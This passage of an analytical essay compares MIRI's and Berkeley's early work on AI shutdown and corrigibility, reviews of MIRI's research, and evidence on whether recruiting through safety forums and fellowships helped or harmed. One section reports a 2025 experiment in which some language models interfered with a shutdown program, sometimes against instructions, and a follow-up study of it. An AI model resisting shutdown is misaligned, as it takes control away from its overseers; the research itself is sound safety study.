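| Works cited | Eight, of which four are by its own authors or Nick Bostrom | Thirteen, of which three are by its own authors and three are on incentives and contracts |
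| First public version | October 2014 | November 2016 |
| Presented at | A workshop of the AAAI conference, January 2015 | The IJCAI conference, August 2017 |

MIRI's team chose its problem by imagining what a very capable AI might do. It wanted a guarantee that would cover any machine the AI went on to build, but had no method that looked likely to provide one. The Berkeley team already had a framework for machines that learn what people want, and chose a question the framework could answer. It also compared a robot to an employee whose contract cannot cover every situation, a problem economists had studied for decades.

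Both teams proved their claims, but MIRI used proofs to find faults in designs, while the Berkeley team used them to show when a design would work. MIRI rejected a design if it found a single counterexample, because a clever agent would look for such loopholes. The Berkeley team proved that its design worked under ideal conditions, then calculated how quickly the benefit shrank as the human became less reliable. MIRI's approach exposed faults that a more optimistic team might have missed, but it produced no usable design. The Berkeley approach gave designers a useful principle, although it fails in some situations where they would most need it.

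Both teams published before their events. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the institute released *Corrigibility* on 18 October, three months before the workshop. The Berkeley paper was online for about nine months before its conference. The two differed more in where follow-up work appeared. By March 2015, a forum for this kind of research had enough follow-up posts to fill *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), while work that built on the Berkeley paper mostly appeared as further papers, including Carey's.

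Two papers are too few to show how much of this difference is due to training. Yudkowsky is self-taught and Soares came to MIRI from Google, but Armstrong, who supplied the main technique in MIRI's paper, worked at Oxford. Yudkowsky and Russell already had strong views about AI, and their teams might have written similar papers wherever the junior authors had studied.

### What outside reviewers thought of MIRI's research

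In 2016 Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review of MIRI's work and asked for five of the institute's best papers or results from the previous 18 months. *Corrigibility* was not among the five. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

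The reviewers found most of the MIRI work they read "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would do substantially more. This is probably the most direct comparison anyone has made between MIRI's research and university research, and it suggests that MIRI's researchers lacked guidance more than ability. But the comparison was an impression from a conversation, and Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by its newer staff.

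One of the five papers, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, received a much better review than the others. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. It was also the only one that had appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference.

The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that objection looks serious. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

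MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the poor reviews are weaker evidence of the quality of the work. Needing that much discussion is also a weakness, because a research group will struggle to find out when it is wrong if outsiders cannot assess its results in a reasonable time.

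Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. The grant was partly a reward for MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right goals. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of that problem.

The fifth item was an early version of *Logical Induction*, which MIRI thought was more impressive than its older work. But MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it that year. After MIRI published it, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed it very favourably. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, that review was a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million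 over three years.

The new grant depended heavily on one anonymous review, and most of the advice Open Philanthropy received still left it sceptical, so the grant did not mean that academics had come to agree with MIRI. Open Philanthropy concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups working on AI risk. It made further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

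A shorter version of *Logical Induction* appeared at an academic conference in 2017, but the full paper had not been through a journal's peer review two years after its release.

### Insularity and slow journals

More recent complaints concern the whole field of AI safety. Eight of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was too insular, and two of them wanted more contact with universities. They thought posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were worse on average because they received less expert review. Ajeya Cotra criticised groups such as MIRI for keeping results secret. She thought secret results were probably not very good, because few people had been able to correct them and a team with something impressive would be tempted to share it.

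Transformer gives examples of problems that insularity can cause. Some academics who study language complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they ignore the usual journals and conferences. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming" AI to scientists' attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. A small group of people who already expected AI to be dangerous wrote most of the scheming papers, so they might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

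People who publish on forums reply that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton points out that someone who expects AGI within two years will not want to spend much of that time writing papers. Peer review is also less rigorous than its reputation suggests, since some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to write their reviews.

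Speed is a good reason to publish early, but it doesn't justify avoiding review altogether, since machine learning academics also post their papers online before a conference accepts them, as the Berkeley team did. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the lack of time has much to do with speed, while the other answers are closer to what critics mean by insularity.

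Companies restrict criticism in other ways, whereas strangers can at least object to a forum post. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said claims about the benefits of AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

### Researchers with both kinds of training

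Christiano attended MIRI's workshops as a Berkeley doctoral student, and by 2016 he had worked with MIRI often enough to complicate Open Philanthropy's review of its research. The funder avoided older papers partly because he might have helped write them. It needed reviewers who understood the problems MIRI studied, but the people who understood them best had often worked on them with MIRI.

Andrew Critch, who helped found CFAR, has a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and returned there after MIRI to work at Russell's centre. Steinhardt, who helped run SPARC, became a professor at Berkeley after advising Open Philanthropy on MIRI. Both would count as forum-trained and academically trained researchers.

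The two sides also shared donors. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the US National Science Foundation all supported the Berkeley team's work on the off-switch game. Private versus public funding therefore cannot by itself explain the differences between the MIRI and Berkeley papers.

University training still offers doctoral students things that forums usually do not: a supervisor, years to learn a subject, and examiners they have to satisfy even if those examiners dislike the project. Forums let newcomers without qualifications argue with leading researchers within days, and forum members are more tolerant of problems that don't yet belong to any discipline. People like Christiano could use the forums to find a problem and their academic training to work on it.

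### What changed with language models

Nine interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 paper on AI systems with the wrong goals contained no experiments, defended the older approach. He said theory was the best researchers could do when they had no highly capable general models to test, though he now thinks the best work is all empirical.

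That defence is reasonable for *Corrigibility*, since no AI in 2014 could have understood what a shutdown button was. It is less convincing for everything MIRI did, because the Berkeley team had no such AI either and still found a version of the problem that other researchers could readily adapt.

Researchers can now test how AI models respond to being shut down. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown program, in some cases after being told to let it run. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then investigated whether the instructions had been ambiguous. In their tests, the models stopped interfering when told clearly that shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. Nanda had come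 to AI safety through the forums, and the pair published their reply on the Alignment Forum, but they used a method familiar to experimental scientists.

Training has moved in the same direction. MATS, for example, gives mathematics little weight when it selects people for experimental research. AI safety has also become a popular subject in university computer science departments. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that universities are "not hurting for students". According to Krueger, most academics regarded the field as very fringe until quite recently.

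The two groups' methods have merged more than their institutions have. Universities cannot afford to train frontier models, and many researchers think they have to join a company to study them. Papers, forum posts and company reports still reach partly separate audiences.

Theorists are also still working on the shutdown problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies MIRI's five requirements in a standard academic model of decisions under uncertainty, and proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five in every situation the model covers. It proposes instead giving an agent several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out unacceptable actions. The result is consistent with the Berkeley theorem, which never covered all five requirements, but it supports MIRI's suspicion that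 combining everything into one score was the wrong approach.

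## Whether forum recruitment helped or harmed, compared with academic training

Graduates of AI safety fellowships seem to enter safety work far more often than capabilities work, so their average effect looks good under almost any assumption about how much safety work it takes to offset capabilities work. The total effect of the forums is much less certain, because the effects of a few people who founded or shaped frontier laboratories could outweigh those of everyone else. Academic training is a poor comparison because most AI doctoral students never meant to work on safety, and the best-known university group that teaches safety began with a large grant from a funder that also supported MIRI and CFAR.

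### Where new AI doctorates go

In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, 31.59% into academia and 1.96% into government, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rest were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. Without them, industry's share was 65%, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. The report's highlights describe the industry share as flat, but only the number of people entering industry was roughly flat, going from 280 to 288. The number going into academia rose from 79 to 145.

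These figures come from the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university computing departments. The newest edition, *Taulbee Survey 2025*, covers degrees awarded in 2024–25 in all computing fields, not only AI. In that edition, industry remained the top destination for new PhDs.

The survey doesn't show how many of these people do capabilities work. Someone in industry might train frontier models, detect credit card fraud or work on an AI lab's safety team, and many professors publish methods that make AI more capable. The figures do show that people with AI doctorates usually go to work for companies, whether or not they were involved with LessWrong.

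A fairer comparison would be with doctoral students who wanted to work on safety. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI, trains some of them, but outcomes are available for only three, who finished at about the same time. CHAI (2020) announced that Rohin Shah would join DeepMind as a research scientist, while Jaime Fernández Fisac would become an assistant professor at Princeton and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT.

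It could easily be chance that two of the three CHAI students became professors. About 28% of that year's new AI PhDs in the three main sectors went into academia. If each CHAI student had the same odds, two or more of the three would end up there about one time in five. CHAI also had more reason to announce impressive jobs than disappointing ones.

Professors also train other people, an effect that a count of first jobs doesn't include. By 2025, Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT had about ten people working on the safety of language models.

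Fellowship alumni also have less formal education than the people in the doctoral figures. In the 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 20% of respondents had a PhD, 40% a master's degree and 40% a bachelor's. Some were still at university. A gap between MATS alumni and new PhDs could therefore reflect differences in age, education or original career goals.

### The groups side by side

| Group | Source and sample | Main destinations | Share in capabilities work | Quality of the evidence |
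|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers | 2024 census, 279 people | Practical computing 37%, AI 15% | Not asked | Volunteers, with committed readers over-represented |
| Effective altruists | 2024 EA Survey, 2,078 people | Research 18.5%, earning to give 15% | Not asked | Volunteers; asked about strategies more than jobs |
| MIRI workshop participants | MIRI's records, 34 people at the 2013 workshops | MIRI hired about a fifth | Unknown | Everyone listed, but few later jobs recorded |
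| CFAR alumni | CFAR's surveys, 894 alumni | About 5% at MIRI or preparing for safety careers | Not asked | Half did not reply; CFAR judged its own results |
| Horizon fellows | A charity recommendation, number not given | Policy or public service | None reported | Second-hand, from a supporter |
| MATS alumni, 2024 | *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 of about 157 | Alignment or control 49%, independent alignment research 29% | 1.4% | Over half did not reply |
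| MATS alumni, later data | A comment on MATS's career records | Safety, by eight to one | About 11% | No published method |
| Nine fellowships | Christopher Clay's dataset, 647 people | Mostly AI safety | 4.5% at frontier laboratories, outside safety teams | Public profiles, read quickly |
| CHAI doctoral students | CHAI, three people | Two in universities, one at DeepMind | Unknown | Tiny sample, announced by the centre |
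| New AI PhDs, 2024 | Stanford HAI, about 460 people | Industry 63%, academia 32% | Unknown | Regular survey, but by sector only |

This comparison omits forum readers who went into trading and those who work at frontier laboratories, because nobody has counted either group. It also omits Open Philanthropy's surveys, because the funder chose respondents partly by their career destinations.

The share of people working in safety is higher in groups that took more effort to join. Anyone can read LessWrong, and most of its readers have ordinary jobs. A MATS fellow has applied, passed several rounds of selection and spent months on a safety project, so much of the difference between the rows must come from who joined each group.

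For almost every group, nobody asked about capabilities work. MATS's newer figures don't settle the question either. In the group-by-group results of its 2025 survey, nearly all of the 106 people were at AI safety organisations, yet about 86 were at frontier laboratories. Either the categories overlap heavily or something went wrong in the coding, and in both cases the results don't separate people making models safer from people making them more powerful.

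### How many capabilities careers one safety career offsets

Suppose that a typical safety researcher does one unit of good over a career, and that *k* typical capabilities researchers together do one unit of harm. If a programme produces *S* safety researchers and *C* capabilities researchers, its net effect is:

net effect = *S* − *C*/*k*

At eight to one, 99 recruits would include 88 in safety and 11 in capabilities. If *k* is 10, the 11 in capabilities do 1.1 units of harm, which leaves a net benefit of 86.9 units.

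| Value of *k* | Net effect of 99 recruits |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87.9 |
| 10 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 85.8 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 1/8 | 0 |

The net effect is harmful only if a typical capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good. Using the 2024 survey's ratio of 35 to one, the threshold would be 35 times as much.

MATS staff have proposed break-even points well above 1. Ryan Kidd's 2023 post on the dangers of building a mass movement, written for MATS, argued that adding one typical fellow to safety would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly matter to the risk, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy discoveries left to make. He considered it very unlikely that a group of fellows would produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and thought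 that if it did, they would do far less harm than the other fellows did good. In 2026 the commenter who gave the eight-to-one ratio, and who presumably works at MATS, put the break-even point closer to 100, though they thought 10 was reasonable too. They did not explain the increase.

Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrated the argument from neglect with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that added 500 to each group would have a very poor record by MATS's standards, but it would still improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

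If only the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers matters, *k* equals that ratio, because adding people in that proportion leaves it unchanged. The proposed values can therefore be checked against the size of the safety field. A count from September 2025 found the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work such as policy, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. With 600 technical safety researchers, a *k* of 10 implies 6,000 capabilities researchers, and a *k* of 100 implies 60,000. Either could be right, depending on whether the total includes only people who improve frontier models or everyone who does machine learning.

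The count is approximate. It is based on a list of organisations, so it misses academics who work on safety in groups whose names don't mention it. One researcher in the area thought this made it a serious underestimate. The count is also too high in places. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The count also includes 25 safety staff at a Cambridge centre, but someone from the centre thought only about a quarter of them should qualify.

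There are two better reasons to doubt the high values of *k*. First, the ratio may be the wrong thing to measure, since 500 more capabilities researchers could bring dangerous AI closer and leave everyone else less time. Second, a fellow who takes a capabilities job is unlikely to be a typical capabilities researcher. Kidd's estimate relies on most such researchers doing work that hardly matters. But MATS fellows know about large language models and have met people at the companies that build them, so those who leave safety may well go where extra talent speeds up AI development most.

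Neither objection alone is likely to push *k* below one eighth. The calculation is much more sensitive to a single recruit whose effect is far from typical. If one recruit does more harm than 86.9 safety careers do good, the total becomes negative.

### Whether safety and capabilities work can be separated

The calculation assumes that each career counts toward either alignment or capabilities. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom answered a post on LessWrong. Most disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. They also tended to disagree that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. Yet they expected their colleagues to hold the opposite view.

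About two-thirds of the respondents wanted AI development to slow down or pause. Berg and colleagues suggest that the respondents think capabilities research is already moving so fast that alignment research adds little to it. But the people doing alignment research are not the best judges of how much it adds, and someone who decided that their work was speeding up AI might have left the field before the survey.

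Careers could be mislabelled in either direction, but the worst case is that some of the 88 safety careers are really capabilities careers. If 44 of them are, and *k* is 10, the total falls to 44 − 5.5 = 38.5. At that value of *k*, labelling errors alone would make the total negative, and the programme harmful, only if more than 79 of the 88 were mislabelled.

The recruits could do net harm if the work mislabelled as safety is unusually damaging. An idea like RLHF, which safety researchers helped turn into a practical way of making chatbots, may matter more to a company than anything a typical engineer does. If each of the 44 people doing mislabelled work does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, they cancel out the other 44, and the 11 people who work openly on capabilities make the total slightly negative.

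One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gave a reason to expect that some alignment research might backfire. Some alignment methods control today's systems but will fail on much more capable ones. A company with such a method can release stronger systems than it otherwise would, and may rely on the method until it fails. The danger is greatest if companies always deploy systems slightly more powerful than their safety methods can handle. The commenter thought much of the research at MATS was of this limited kind, but didn't think this was necessarily a mistake, because someone has to control the next system before anyone can solve the problem for later ones. They no longer believed the most extreme version of the argument, in which nearly all such work backfires.

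This objection is hard to test because a method that will fail later looks successful while it still works. The objection also concerns which research a programme supports, so a fellowship could respond by choosing different mentors without recruiting fewer people.

### Averages and unusual people

People recruited into AI careers probably differ too much in their effects for an average to describe them well. Most will write papers or code that somebody else might have written a little later, but one might start a laboratory or invent a method that every company adopts.

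Suppose, for illustration, that one recruit in 1,000 does 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm per 99 recruits is 990 units, far more than the 86.9 units of good from everybody else. About nine times out of ten, a survey of all 99 would still look excellent because none of them would be that harmful. Larger surveys of ordinary fellows help only slowly, since even a survey of 500 has a 61% chance of missing anyone that harmful.

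The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. One recruit in 1,000 might do 10,000 units of good, perhaps by finding a method that makes powerful AI safe or persuading a government to act in time. Recruitment would then be hugely beneficial, but that wouldn't show up in the survey either. Career counts are therefore poor evidence of recruitment's total effect, though they describe typical recruits well.

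It might be possible to influence whether extreme benefit or extreme harm is more likely. People who want power, or who are very confident in their own plans, seem more likely to have an enormous effect, good or bad. Bankman-Fried was an enthusiastic recruit to effective altruism, and nobody in 2014 would have included his later conduct in a table of career outcomes. Selecting for ambition, as programmes that hope for founders tend to do, would raise the chance of both extremes.

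### What the recruits would have done otherwise

All 88 safety careers count as the programme's effect only if none of these people would have worked on safety without it. Some would have, and others would have started later. The table below applies three invented assumptions to the same 99 recruits, with *k* set to 10.

| What the programme changed | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Every recruit's choice of field | 86.9 |
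| A quarter of the safety careers, but all the capabilities careers | 20.9 |
| Everyone started one year earlier in a 20-year career | 4.3 |

All three totals are positive, but the margin shrinks. If the programme only brought people in a year early, one recruit who did as much harm as five safety careers do good would make the total negative, provided they would not have done the same harm anyway. That condition may not hold, because a person talented and driven enough to start an AI company might have done so without visiting a forum.

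In his 2023 post, Kidd defended the programme with a different counterfactual. The typical MATS fellow at the time was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% of fellows were undergraduates. Kidd thought most would have ended up in AI regardless. On that assumption, a fellow who goes into capabilities after the programme adds no harm, because they would have done that work anyway. One who moves from capabilities into safety adds the good of a safety career and removes the harm of a capabilities career, for a gain of 1.1 units when *k* is 10.

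The doctoral figures support Kidd's argument in the case of machine learning students, since most new AI PhDs already go into industry. They are weaker evidence in the case of physicists and mathematicians, who have many other options. Kidd himself became interested in AI risk during a physics doctorate.

His argument fits the early forum recruits worst. Scott Garrabrant was heading for a career in mathematics, Neel Nanda was heading for one in finance, and Daniel Kokotajlo was a philosophy student. For people like them, the forums changed whether they worked on AI at all. That makes their safety work a larger gain, but it also means the forums would deserve more of the blame if someone with a similar background went on to do capabilities work.

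MATS also tried to put off people who only wanted a way into the industry. In 2023 it paid much less than its typical fellow could earn from an industry internship, and it required applicants to answer detailed questions about AI safety. The pay was still well above academic salaries, so it would have deterred an engineer more than a doctoral student.

Recruits might also have done good outside AI. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one person asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people, or a career in public health, should give up that work for AI safety. The commenter had met dozens of people in this position who seemed to feel pressured to switch, whatever their skills. The break-even calculation leaves out this loss because it assigns no value to recruits' previous careers.

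A reply conceded that some people should stay in their current work. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, has tried to word its decision emails so that applicants better suited to other work consider it, without discouraging capable people who doubt themselves. The same reply mentioned two doctors from public health who were doing exceptional work on AI risk, but two successes don't show that switching is usually a good idea. The field also needs recruiters, managers and policy staff, so whether someone should switch will depend a lot on the person.

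### Whether universities would have taken up the problem in time

If universities would have developed the same research at the same speed, the forums mainly changed where it happened. Some academics started early. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, before Overcoming Bias, and Shane Legg finished his thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008 under an academic supervisor. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has worked on the subject since about 2011.

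But in the 2025 count of technical AI safety organisations, no other university group dates from before 2016. CHAI, one of the first, opened in August 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave it $5.6 million that month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The grant was about 11 times as large as the one MIRI received that year. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) describes CHAI as part of Berkeley's main AI laboratory, supported by independent donors who share its aims.

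A grant-maker with roots in effective altruism paid for much of CHAI's start, so the centre's history cannot show what universities would have done alone. Its founder had his own reasons for worrying about AI and might have found other money, but without the movement Berkeley would probably have had a smaller centre, or a later one. He also helped the movement, because as a respected professor he made the subject easier for other academics to take seriously.

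University groups have grown since. They account for about 125 of the 620 technical researchers at organisations active in 2025, or a fifth, and are the part of the field that the count is most likely to have missed.

The strongest reason to think universities would have caught up is that academics respond to systems they can study. AI safety became popular in computer science departments as language models improved, and much of that interest would presumably have come without LessWrong. On this view, the forums gave the field a head start of several years, and their benefit depends on how useful those years were.

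If the field averaged 100 people over the seven years before 2023, a guess based on its size in 2022, it did 700 person-years of work in that time. At its 2025 size, the technical field does that much in 14 months. If forum recruits also made advanced AI arrive more than 14 months sooner, then by a simple count of working time, the field lost more work than it gained by starting early.

The count may understate the harm of losing time now, because work on today's models is probably more useful, year for year, than work done before such models existed. But it also leaves out what early researchers contributed. They trained many of the 600 people in the field in 2025, chose the problems and founded the organisations that employ them. A field starting from nothing in 2023 would be much smaller today. Fellowships probably also contributed a lot to the field's growth. MATS claims that 80% of its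 446 fellows work in AI safety. That would be about 357 people, more than the technical field's entire growth between 2022 and 2025, though some of them joined later or work on policy and so don't count towards that growth.

### Bergal's case for recruitment and the case against

Asya Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that someone who takes a little time to persuade an equally talented friend to spend the rest of their career on AI risk nearly doubles their own lifetime effect. This works only if such persuasion often succeeds, and her surveys and conversations have convinced her that it does. Her team at Coefficient Giving has 11 people and gave away over $150 million in 2025.

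A multiplier increases whatever the work achieves, good or bad, so Bergal's argument also depends on the work being good on average. She accepts that recruitment can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make things worse. Even allowing for Bankman-Fried, her best guess is that groups working on global catastrophic risks have done far more good than harm. She calls this an overall assessment and leaves most of the opposing arguments aside. Her guess is informed, but her job is to fund the programmes in question.

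A commenter on her post raised the most serious objection. Loosely speaking, efforts to get people to care about existential risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter argued that recruitment has probably done much more harm than good so far if those companies count, but wasn't sure that they should.

Sam Altman made a similar claim as a compliment in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding when few took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he may also have enjoyed telling one of his fiercest critics that he had helped speed up AGI.

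Forum recruitment is more to blame for some companies than for others. Legg was interested in superintelligence before LessWrong existed, so the forums did not give DeepMind its central idea, even if people around them helped it find money. The evidence for a link to OpenAI is Altman's own statement. Anthropic has the closest links to the forums, through its early employees and investors, but its founders left a company that was already building large language models, and some of them would probably have kept building them wherever they worked.

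Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits broadly too. He said that if the movement deserves blame for the companies, it also deserves credit for its long public record of warning about AI and trying to solve the problem, and for being one of the few places people now turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the companies' acceleration of AI, but he also found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative.

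Bergal agreed with much of this. She did not think the movement had sped up AI so much that society would have gained a lot of useful time without it. She argued that, without the movement, the world would face much the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare.

Her reply depends on two estimates that nobody has made well. The first is by how many years DeepMind and OpenAI hastened advanced AI. Without them, Google or another company might have built similar systems a year later or ten years later. The second is what people would have done with the extra time. An extra decade would have done little good if almost nobody had studied AI risk, but it might have done a great deal if universities had gradually noticed the problem. Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can make such estimates reliably.

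The case against recruitment is weaker for programmes running in 2026, which could be worth funding even if the forums did harm in 2012. AI now attracts so much money and talent from people who have never worried about its risks that one more fellow in a capabilities job adds little. Bergal expects any future acceleration of AI progress to be much smaller than any in the past.

One commenter guessed that about half the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and said they would already put less effort into attracting beginners. Others replied that newcomers now learn with help from the same models, or that people in AI safety do most of their good by explaining the situation to others and helping governments and companies coordinate. Bergal has seen even university students go from first interest to useful work in under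 a year. If the commenter is right, new capabilities researchers will soon fall behind AI systems too, so automation would shrink both the good and the harm that recruits do without changing which is larger.

Habryka believes some recruitment programmes are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad, and that the bad ones undermine what the good ones achieve. He roughly judges a programme by what its recruits have an incentive to do once they arrive. He opposes sending them where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and favours giving them jobs whose main purpose is to help others understand what is happening. By this test, a job on a frontier laboratory's safety team could count against a programme, although every survey in the table would record it as a success. When another commenter asked which programmes he had in mind,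 Habryka named none and said his judgement did not reduce to a short rule.
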